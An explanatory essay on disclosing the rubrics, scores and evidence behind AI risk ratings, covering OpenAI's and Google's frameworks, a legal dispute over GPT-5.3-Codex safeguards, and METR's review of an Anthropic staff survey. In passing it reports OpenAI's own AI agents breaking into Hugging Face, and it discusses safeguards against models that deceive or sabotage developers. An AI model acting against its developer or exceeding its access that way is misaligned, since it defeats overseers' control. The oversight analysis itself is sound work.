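# Publishing the rubric behind AI risk ratings

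## The parts of a risk rating and what publishing the rubric means

A risk rating is a short label or number that sums up how dangerous something is. Security teams score software flaws out of 10, emergency departments sort patients by urgency, and credit agencies grade borrowers by letter. AI companies now give their own models similar ratings ("low risk", "High capability"), and outside testers and people who report AI incidents also use such ratings ("critical severity"). Often they publish the label but withhold some or all of the scores, rules and evidence behind it.

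People who want the rest published expect publication to help resolve disagreements about ratings, to hold raters to account, and to reveal bias. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

Most AI risk ratings start from a few kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or behave harmfully, often with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around the model's safety restrictions. Developers publish their testing methods and results in a model report, also called a system card or model card.

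Neither kind of test measures risk directly. A capability evaluation shows what a model can do under test conditions, but the harm that follows also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards are in place, and what those users could have done without it. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely compare the model with alternatives such as ordinary web search. A red-team test that finds no problems is also weak evidence that a model is safe. What testers find depends on factors including the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Someone therefore has to use judgement to turn test results into a rating.

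### The parts of a rating

The evidence behind a risk rating is test results, transcripts, incident logs and expert opinion. A rater uses it to assign base metrics, the component scores for one particular case. The rubric is the written rule that sets which components the rater scores, how to score them, and how the scores combine. The verdict is the final rating alone. A threshold is the level at which the verdict changes or some action becomes compulsory. An override is a change that someone makes to the verdict by judgement rather than by applying the rubric.

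Ordinary risk management settles several of these at different times. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual sequence, in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, later analyses how likely and how severe the harm is, and then compares the result with the criteria. The order matters because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the scores can pick one that the model passes.

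The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the scores. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, compares a hypothetical country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to another with four 6s. If the index averages the scores, both countries get 6. If it multiplies them and takes the fourth root, the first country gets 2.14 and the second still gets 6. A high score makes up for low ones much less under multiplication than under averaging. The handbook describes the weights in such an index as "essentially value judgements", whatever statistical method produces them. Letting good safeguards make up for a dangerous capability in a risk rubric is also essentially a value judgement.

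### Five levels of disclosure

A rater can publish more or less of all this. In rising order, the levels are:

1. the verdict only;
2. the verdict and the rubric;
3. the verdict, the rubric and the base metrics of the case;
4. all of these, with a reason for each metric;
5. all of these, with the underlying evidence.

Publishing the rubric is separate from publishing the base metrics, just as a school can put its marking scheme online and keep its pupils' marks secret.

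In an invented example, four assessors rate the same AI model for the risk that criminals will use it in cyberattacks. Each assessor gives 1 to 5 points for capability (how much the model helps an attacker), for access (how easily an attacker can get hold of it) and for safeguard weakness (how easily its protections give way), then adds up the points. A total of 3 to 6 is Low, 7 to 10 is Medium and 11 to 15 is High.

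| Assessor | Capability | Access | Safeguard weakness | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Medium |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Medium |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Medium |
| David | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | High |

The verdicts alone don't show how much the assessors disagree. Ana, Ben and Chloe reach the same verdict, but Ana and Ben disagree as widely as the scale allows on two of the three components. Ana thinks the model is dangerous and well guarded, while Ben thinks it is weak and badly guarded, so they would presumably want different things done about it. David reaches a different verdict from Chloe, although their scores differ by only one point on one component.

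The rubric alone does little to correct this. Readers can use it to object to the rule, for instance by arguing that capability should count double, which would make Ana's total 14 and Ben's 10. But 70 of the 125 possible sets of scores come out as Medium, so someone who knows only the rubric and the verdict can't tell which of the 70 an assessor chose.

The base metrics show it, and they also let the reader redo the sum. *A system for rating the stability and strength of medical evidence* describes this as a strength of GRADE, a widely used method for grading medical evidence: a reader who thinks the analyst scored one component too harshly can change it and work out a new grade. Here, a reader who shares Chloe's view of the safeguards can take a point off David's total and arrive at Medium. (Software vulnerability scores often come with a vector string, a compact list of components that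 serves this purpose.) Readers can also see when somebody has overridden the result, for example if David's employer publishes "Medium" next to scores that add up to 11.

The scores don't show why Chloe gave 3 and David gave 4. Suppose Chloe wrote that the safeguards stopped 18 of 20 known jailbreaks, and David wrote that the other two worked on every request he tried. They are rating the same test but disagree about what a 4 means, so the rubric needs better wording. If David had instead written that he tested an older version of the model, a retest might settle the disagreement. Raters using GRADE are expected to give reasons this specific, and *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* lists the need to explain each downgrade clearly as one of the method's main advantages.

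An outsider needs the evidence itself to check that the figure of 18 out of 20 is right, or that the 20 jailbreaks were a fair selection. Even simple-looking results can need this kind of checking. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions). It traces the score to a single outside source, which reported accuracy on the advanced part of one version of the benchmark.

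The case for secrecy is also strongest for the evidence. A published jailbreak is an information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm, and developers can train later models on published test questions, which spoils the test. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from an international group of government AI institutes, recommends transparency by default, down to the instruction rubric for human graders. It recommends withholding sensitive datasets, attack methods and a large share of test questions from the public, while letting trusted bodies and the developer see more. The case for withholding base metrics is weaker, because a score of 4 for safeguard weakness, published without the evidence, might help attackers find an easy target but gives them no method.

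A company that explains only its flattering scores may leave readers worse informed than if it had published its scores without reasons. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if reported selectively, and that developers have an interest in favourable results.

### Measuring, locating and settling disagreement

To find out whether any of this reduces disagreement, someone has to measure disagreement. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same case the same score. The plain percentage flatters the raters, since two people who labelled cases at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

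κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. Two of them agree on 17, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. One labels 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. By chance they would both say "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the recordings and both say "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. With so few recordings, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.38 to 1.00.

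Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every case gets the same answer. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports that eight raters who tried out a hospital checklist reached 97% agreement on one item but a kappa of 0.027. An AI rating that comes out "low" for almost every model would have the same problem. The labels for kappa values also depend on the scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* uses two scales, and a kappa of 0.69 is "substantial" agreement on one and "moderate" on the other. Even when kappa is high, the raters may all be wrong, because kappa measures only whether they agree.

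Two people locate a disagreement when they find the fact, definition or value they disagree about, and they settle it when one of them changes their mind or both accept a way to decide. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, Atkins, Briss and colleagues (2005) tested an early version of GRADE in a way that separates these two steps. Seventeen judges worked alone through 12 medical questions. For each question, they scored the quality of the evidence on every outcome, the importance of each outcome, the overall quality of the evidence and the balance of benefits and harms, and then made a recommendation. Agreement (kappa) was 0.395 for the quality of evidence on single outcomes but 0.270 for overall quality, because disagreements about the components had accumulated in the overall rating.

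One question was whether doctors should give depressed patients SSRIs, a newer class of antidepressant, rather than the older tricyclics. Two pairs of judges roughly resembled the invented assessors. The first pair gave identical scores for the quality of evidence on all three outcomes, and their importance scores differed by a single point, but one recommended "do it" and the other "don't do it". They disagreed at the step in between, where one saw a net benefit and the other saw none. The second pair both chose "probably do it", although one had scored deaths by poisoning as critical to the decision (8 out of 9) and the other as unimportant (3).

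Most of the judges then met to discuss their scores, and they reached consensus on the quality of evidence for all but 5 of the 48 outcomes. Much of the disagreement had come from gaps in the information they had, and they decided to add footnotes with the reasons for each judgement. They could identify the remaining disagreements but not resolve them. For three of the five unsettled outcomes, they could not agree on how little data counts as "sparse". On fluoride in drinking water, they could not agree on how much dental fluorosis and bone fractures matter. On hormone replacement therapy, they weighed the benefits against the harms differently.

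This is encouraging but limited evidence that publication resolves disagreements. All 17 judges co-wrote the paper, they talked face to face, and no comparison group discussed verdicts without the component scores. Better evidence would be a public dispute that ended because someone could see the component scores, or a trial in which raters moved closer to agreement with the scores than without them. A case in which people only found the source of their disagreement would support the weaker but often useful claim that publication helps locate disagreements.

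### What would count as accountability, and as detecting bias

Publishing a document does not by itself hold anyone to account. *EvalCards* (2025) lists what else is needed: a named evaluator, a procedure for challenging claims, a team responsible for replying, published deadlines, and corrections when a challenge succeeds. Publishing has made raters accountable if an outsider used a published component to challenge a rating, and the rater then had to correct it, defend it or face some consequence for it. If raters can publish everything and ignore the objections, that is evidence against the claim. A rater who has already settled on "Medium" can also cheat by choosing whichever of the 70 combinations looks most respectable. Publishing reasons and evidence makes this harder, while publishing the scores alone does little to prevent it.

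Bias in a rating is a systematic lean in one direction because of something that should not matter, such as who built the model or who is paying the rater. A single case almost never shows it. In the obstetric example of Vanbelle and colleagues, one of five doctors labels 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others label 30% to 45% abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for the whole group and 0.75 without that doctor. The comparison exposes an outlier but can't show who is right, because that doctor may be the only one catching the real problems. To call the difference bias, we would need to know how the births turned out or have some other independent standard.

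In that example, the verdicts alone revealed the outlier. Publishing component scores improves bias detection only where they show a pattern that the verdicts would hide, such as a rater who is lenient on one component and makes up for it by being strict on another.

In AI there is often no second rater to compare with. Reuel and colleagues gathered more than 100,000 published test results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the groups. When there is only one rater, an outsider has to look for warning signs in that rater's own scores. In the invented rubric, many totals of 10 and hardly any of 11 would be a reason to look closer, but someone who saw only the published verdicts would just see a large number of Mediums.

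## Dangerous-capability ratings in AI developers' model reports

An AI developer usually writes the rubric for rating how dangerous its own model is, runs most of the tests, decides the rating and chooses what to publish. OpenAI and Google each have a public framework that sets out how the rating should work. Outsiders have to look for the scores and the reasoning in the model reports that both companies publish with their major releases.

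### How OpenAI reaches a verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in the biological and chemical category if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical mostly covers new kinds of threat, such as a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. An earlier version of the framework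 included "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its work.

No test directly measures "meaningful" help to a novice, so OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests that it picks in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by the company's leadership. If a model stays below the thresholds, the group may conclude that it is not High. Passing them does not automatically make a model High, because the group also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and can ask for more evidence, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the company's board can reverse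 it.

This makes overrides hard to spot, because OpenAI's rubric yields nothing definite until the committee has used its judgement.

The process is easiest to follow in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past severe cyberattacks all took three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. OpenAI tested the first skill with professional "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. It tested the second with Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, and the third with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three.

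OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks have no active defenders. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule High out. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, an outside commentary, praised this as the right way to handle uncertainty.

According to the card, the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it was not consistent enough, so the rule could produce a lower rating. The new model completed 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios and the older one completed 8. The two did equally well on the puzzles, and on CVE-Bench the new model scored 90% and the older one 87%. But the card's text gives no figures for the three thresholds. If CVE-Bench alone decided whether a model was consistent enough, the threshold must lie between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap that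 helped change the rating would be about three runs out of 102. OpenAI may well have relied on other evidence of consistency, but an outsider can't check.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the other GPT-5 models. The model scored below the median expert's 42% at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but above the median expert's 22.1% on a set of virology questions. Neither the card nor the framework has a rule for combining conflicting results.

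The published scores also differ from the ones OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For that decision, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that a cautious model does not look less capable than it is. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which OpenAI says is why the model's charted score dips. Anyone who compared the charted score with a threshold would underestimate the model.

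The Critical level first mattered in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was about to release. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards, but does not say what those safeguards are. OpenAI had therefore published its definition of Critical well before it had worked out what that rating would require. By 18 August, it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

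### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Its main unit is the "Critical Capability Level", the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for harm that is significant but not severe.

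Google's "early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to a capability level. For critical levels, Google also sets alert thresholds, which a model should cross before it reaches the level. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, and usually to stronger safeguards. But if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when an alert comes too early, but it means Google can move a threshold after a model has crossed it, and the framework contains no numbers that would let an outsider notice.

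Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", but it is less clear about who does that analysis. Before an external release, the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, by contrast, names both the committee and the person who can overrule it.

Both companies also let their competitors' behaviour affect which safeguards a model needs, so the same model could need different safeguards a year later. Google may accept more risk from a model if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but it promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.

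A test score doesn't settle the verdict in either framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, makes the related complaint that OpenAI generally does not state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Relying on judgement isn't a fault in itself, since nobody yet knows which benchmark score corresponds to a real increase in the risk of an attack. But it means the model report has to explain how the company got from the scores to the verdict.

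### What three model reports left out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how model reports should describe chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew up a checklist. The checklist covers how many questions the test had, who graded the answers, how human experts scored, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard covers only reporting, so a bad test could score well if the developer described it fully.

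Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down why. For lack of time, only one analyst did this first round on the Gemini report. All three authors then went through the marks together and voted in a few cases where they still disagreed. They also sent their marks to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. They still think reasonable people could apply the same rubric and reach different marks.

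Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, and eight were met fully. These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make each one look better than it was. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test but 8 of 22 on another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The reports often missed different criteria. On a virology test that all three companies used, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores.

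None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The missing items included an example question, full details of elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to get the best performance out of a model), and a description of results that would have falsified the company's conclusion.

For anyone trying to understand a rating, the worst omission is probably the results that would have changed it. A company that concludes "not High" should be able to say which results would have led it to conclude "High". Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the tests influenced the verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole rather than by a rigid rule. They suggest that a company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which it could later revise.

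Missing context can also change what a score seems to mean. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology than its predecessor. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which means o3 solved about a quarter more of the problems.

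The likely reason is that better models could no longer score higher on the easier format. A model may need to recognise only one fact to pick a single correct answer, but it has to judge every option to find all the correct ones. Guessing is also less effective. With five options, for example, a guesser picks a single right answer 20% of the time but the right combination only about 3% of the time.

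OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The two comparisons also used slightly different sets of questions and different testers, so the format may not account for all of the difference. No one has shown that the harder test would have changed o3's rating. But readers could easily take the equal scores of 59% as evidence that nothing had changed, and a sentence about what the easier format might hide would have warned them against this.

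In June 2025, critics of the same reports complained more broadly that the companies reported strong results and then concluded that the models were safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten human experts on most of its biology tests. OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of High but did not explain which result would have moved them into that rating. The critics also suspected that weak elicitation was making models look less capable than they were. On one test of AI research skills, Google DeepMind's reported score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts.

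One person replied that the companies might be right to set the bar so high. Benchmark questions are short and self-contained, while real projects need long memory and learning on the job, so a model could beat experts on the questions and still be of limited use to a novice. The person who argued this agreed, though, that it was a problem when a company didn't explain its reasoning. Another person, responding to the critics' prediction that even good tests would rarely change a company's decisions, asked who decides what counts as a good test.

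The point about memory is a decent defence of the verdicts, and the companies may even have had it in mind. It doesn't excuse the reports, which left readers to come up with it themselves.

### What a later report added

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex explains more of the reasoning than the o3 report, published less than a year earlier, although some of the features that make it better were already present in 2025. OpenAI gives the number of questions on its protocol test (108) and its virology test (350), and describes the 19 scientists whose scores it used for comparison on the protocol test. For another test, made from 52 unpublished laboratory procedures, it gives an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 12. In cybersecurity, the requirement to pass three named tests is a rough falsification condition, because a model that clearly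 failed one of them would not have been rated High on that evidence.

The text of the card also includes no example question from the biology tests. It describes the virology test as multiple choice but does not specify which answer formats the model and the experts used, the detail that mattered for o3 and o1. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI concludes that two tests rule out High but does not state what scores would have failed to rule it out.

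### Reasons for withholding

Some of the missing material is dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, produced the main industry guidance on what is safe to publish, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which has three tiers.

| Who should see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, results on public benchmarks, main findings (including the overall risk level) and limitations |
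| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| Only those responsible for safeguarding the model, such as the developer and sometimes government | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

Few people would object to keeping a working exploit in the bottom tier, but "detailed interpretation of the results" is a harder case. It includes what a test score implies about risk, which was the weak point of the 2025 reports, and the Forum's default is to keep the detail from the public. Parts of it could do harm, such as an analysis showing which step in making a weapon the model helps with most. But a sentence such as "we would have rated this model High if it had beaten the median expert on three of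 our four tests" seems harmless, because an attacker learns nothing from it about how to make a weapon. It might draw attention to a model that is close to the High threshold, but publishing a rating of High also draws attention to a model.

The Forum also notes that the right tier can depend on the result. Some experts think a developer should disclose more than usual when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less sensitive information to protect. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level. Publishing details is most hazardous for the most dangerous models, but the public also has the greatest interest in knowing whether those models' ratings are right.

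To avoid publishing hazardous information, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements when a company said it had left something out because it was sensitive. Information hazards are therefore a poor excuse for the low marks in 2025, since a company could have withheld sensitive details and still met the criteria.

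Test leakage is a good reason to keep most of a question set private, because later models may learn the answers in training, but it hardly justifies publishing no questions at all. A single example gives away little, and the developer can black out the pathogen's name, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Even the Forum recommends publishing one example question from a benchmark, but all three companies left it out.

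OpenAI's framework also allows redactions to protect intellectual property. This makes sense for elicitation methods, because good tools and prompts may have taken months to build and would be useful to both competitors and attackers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many experts still want developers to publish these methods, but it could not find enough agreement to put them in the public tier. Trade secrecy is not a convincing reason to withhold expert scores and confidence intervals. Google DeepMind published one of these for the virology test while its competitors published the other, and none of them seems to have been harmed by it. Some of the missing facts were already in the academic papers that introduced the benchmarks.

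Haste is a more believable explanation for omissions like these. McCaslin and colleagues describe several teams testing and reviewing a model under intense time pressure before a commercial launch. But a company short of time can reuse last year's template, and STREAM includes a three-page one. The company can also write down before testing begins which results would falsify its conclusion. Astra shows how quickly a company can publish when it wants to. OpenAI ran its evaluations over a few days, reached its conclusion one night, and announced it the next day. In that time it could publish a provisional verdict, with fuller evidence to follow.

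A simpler explanation for the missing falsification conditions may be that the companies don't have any. Both frameworks leave the final step to judgement, and a committee that weighs all the evidence together may not know in advance what would change its mind. If so, asking a company to publish its rule will not help much. The company would first have to make one, or at least describe how its committee weighed the evidence in the case at hand.

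Legal exposure gives companies a reason to avoid precise thresholds. These are easier to break than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against them. This motive is easier to infer than to document. In California, where the law now holds large developers to their published frameworks, vague wording has turned out to carry legal risks too.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Each company writes its own framework, so it largely chooses which promises the state can enforce.

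OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that the model's High rating in cybersecurity required, but it did not dispute the rating itself.

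The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in the OpenAI framework. In the entry for High cybersecurity, one column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", to protect against a model that deceives or sabotages the company while its own staff are using it. The column includes no condition about autonomy. In the column beside it, which describes the risks, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around its controls could undermine the company's other safety work "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

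The Midas Project read the list of safeguards literally, so that any model rated High in cybersecurity needs protection against misalignment. OpenAI says the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need that protection. It said so in the system card, where it called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to make it clearer. OpenAI had therefore noticed the problem before the complaint became news, but it did not amend the framework before the release, as The Midas Project argued it should have. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the criteria that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

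Two other passages in the framework are relevant to the question. The entry for long-range autonomy, in a separate table, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. This requirement could apply to every such model or, because it appears under autonomy, only to those that are also autonomous. In an appendix, OpenAI lists claims it could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability".

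The appendix suggests a reading between OpenAI's and the Midas Project's. The requirement would apply to every model that is High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI could meet it by giving its safety committee a documented case, with evidence, that the model lacks autonomy. The text seems to fit this reading, or the Midas Project's, better than OpenAI's, because the condition about autonomy appears where OpenAI describes the risk but not where it lists what it must do.

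Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown any, based on proxy tests and internal experts' judgement. In the card, though, the company admits that it has no robust tests or thresholds for this capability, and the evidence there is mixed. OpenAI writes that the Cyber Range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government institute found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the realistic multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

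OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule High out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of that capability. If OpenAI had used the cybersecurity standard for both, it would probably have had to provide the disputed safeguards, which it said it was not ready to do. It monitored internal use only after the fact, and said this would not be adequate for a formal report on those risks.

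That is a warning sign of bias, since OpenAI used the looser standard where a strict one would have required safeguards it did not have. But it isn't proof, because the strict standard in cybersecurity also had drawbacks for OpenAI, including limits on what some customers could do with the model, and the company may have lacked a good enough test of autonomy to apply the same standard there. Outsiders could notice the difference only because OpenAI had published its reasons and not just the verdict "High".

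The framework and the card narrowed the dispute to how far one condition reached and how strong the evidence on autonomy was, but did not settle it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. At that stage, OpenAI had been forced to defend itself in public, a modest form of accountability, and had promised better wording, but it had not conceded a breach or paid a penalty.

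In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its wider safety work, including practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents may mean that a regulator can enforce fewer of OpenAI's promises, depending on how California treats them.

A more drastic revision followed that summer, after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and set out plans for tighter security and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. Nobody has shown that the safeguards in dispute in February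 would have prevented the break-in, but the dispute and the break-in concerned the same danger, a capable model acting against its developer's wishes during internal use. The break-in and Astra did more than the complaint to push OpenAI to rewrite its rules. SB 53 played little part. The Next Web reported that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

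## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's reviews of them

OpenAI's critics in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had to rely on what the company had published. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also shows some of its unpublished evidence to an outside evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which then publishes a review of Anthropic's rating. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

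Two of METR's reviews and its longest investigation concern automated research and development (R&D). An AI model that could do an AI researcher's job might let its developer build stronger models faster than anyone could make them safe. A model that could do a biologist's or chemist's job might speed up work on weapons.

### The survey behind "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first of a series, rated as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs the argument as follows. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field and treats it as an early proxy for the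 others, so the risk was very low in all of them.

The first step was hard to prove because Opus 4.6 already scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show what it could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and summed up the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

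METR saw the questionnaire, whose crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at one in a million would have ticked the same box. Even 16 ticks in that box would have been consistent with a nearly even chance that the model could soon do a junior researcher's job, which nobody would call very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

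Five of the 16 respondents had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their view of the model's abilities on reflection. Some may well have misread the question, but others could have misread it in the opposite direction, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk, so any mistaken "unlikely" answers went uncorrected. METR added that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It considered this a minor problem because Anthropic's summaries of the conversations showed no sign of strong pressure, but it did not see the conversations themselves.

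One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no in its summary. METR proposed a more accurate version, in which one participant did not answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

The wording of the form may have pushed answers the same way. Its title included ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to apply, and its opening line described the survey as a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own randomised trials had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

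Part of this was already public, because Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers in the system card for Opus 4.6. METR learned about the survey's leading title and the missing answer from private correspondence. Neither detail would help anyone build a weapon or a better model. Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive material from METR's review but redacted nothing, so it is hard to see what it gained by leaving the questionnaire out of its own report.

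### Agreeing with the verdict but not the argument

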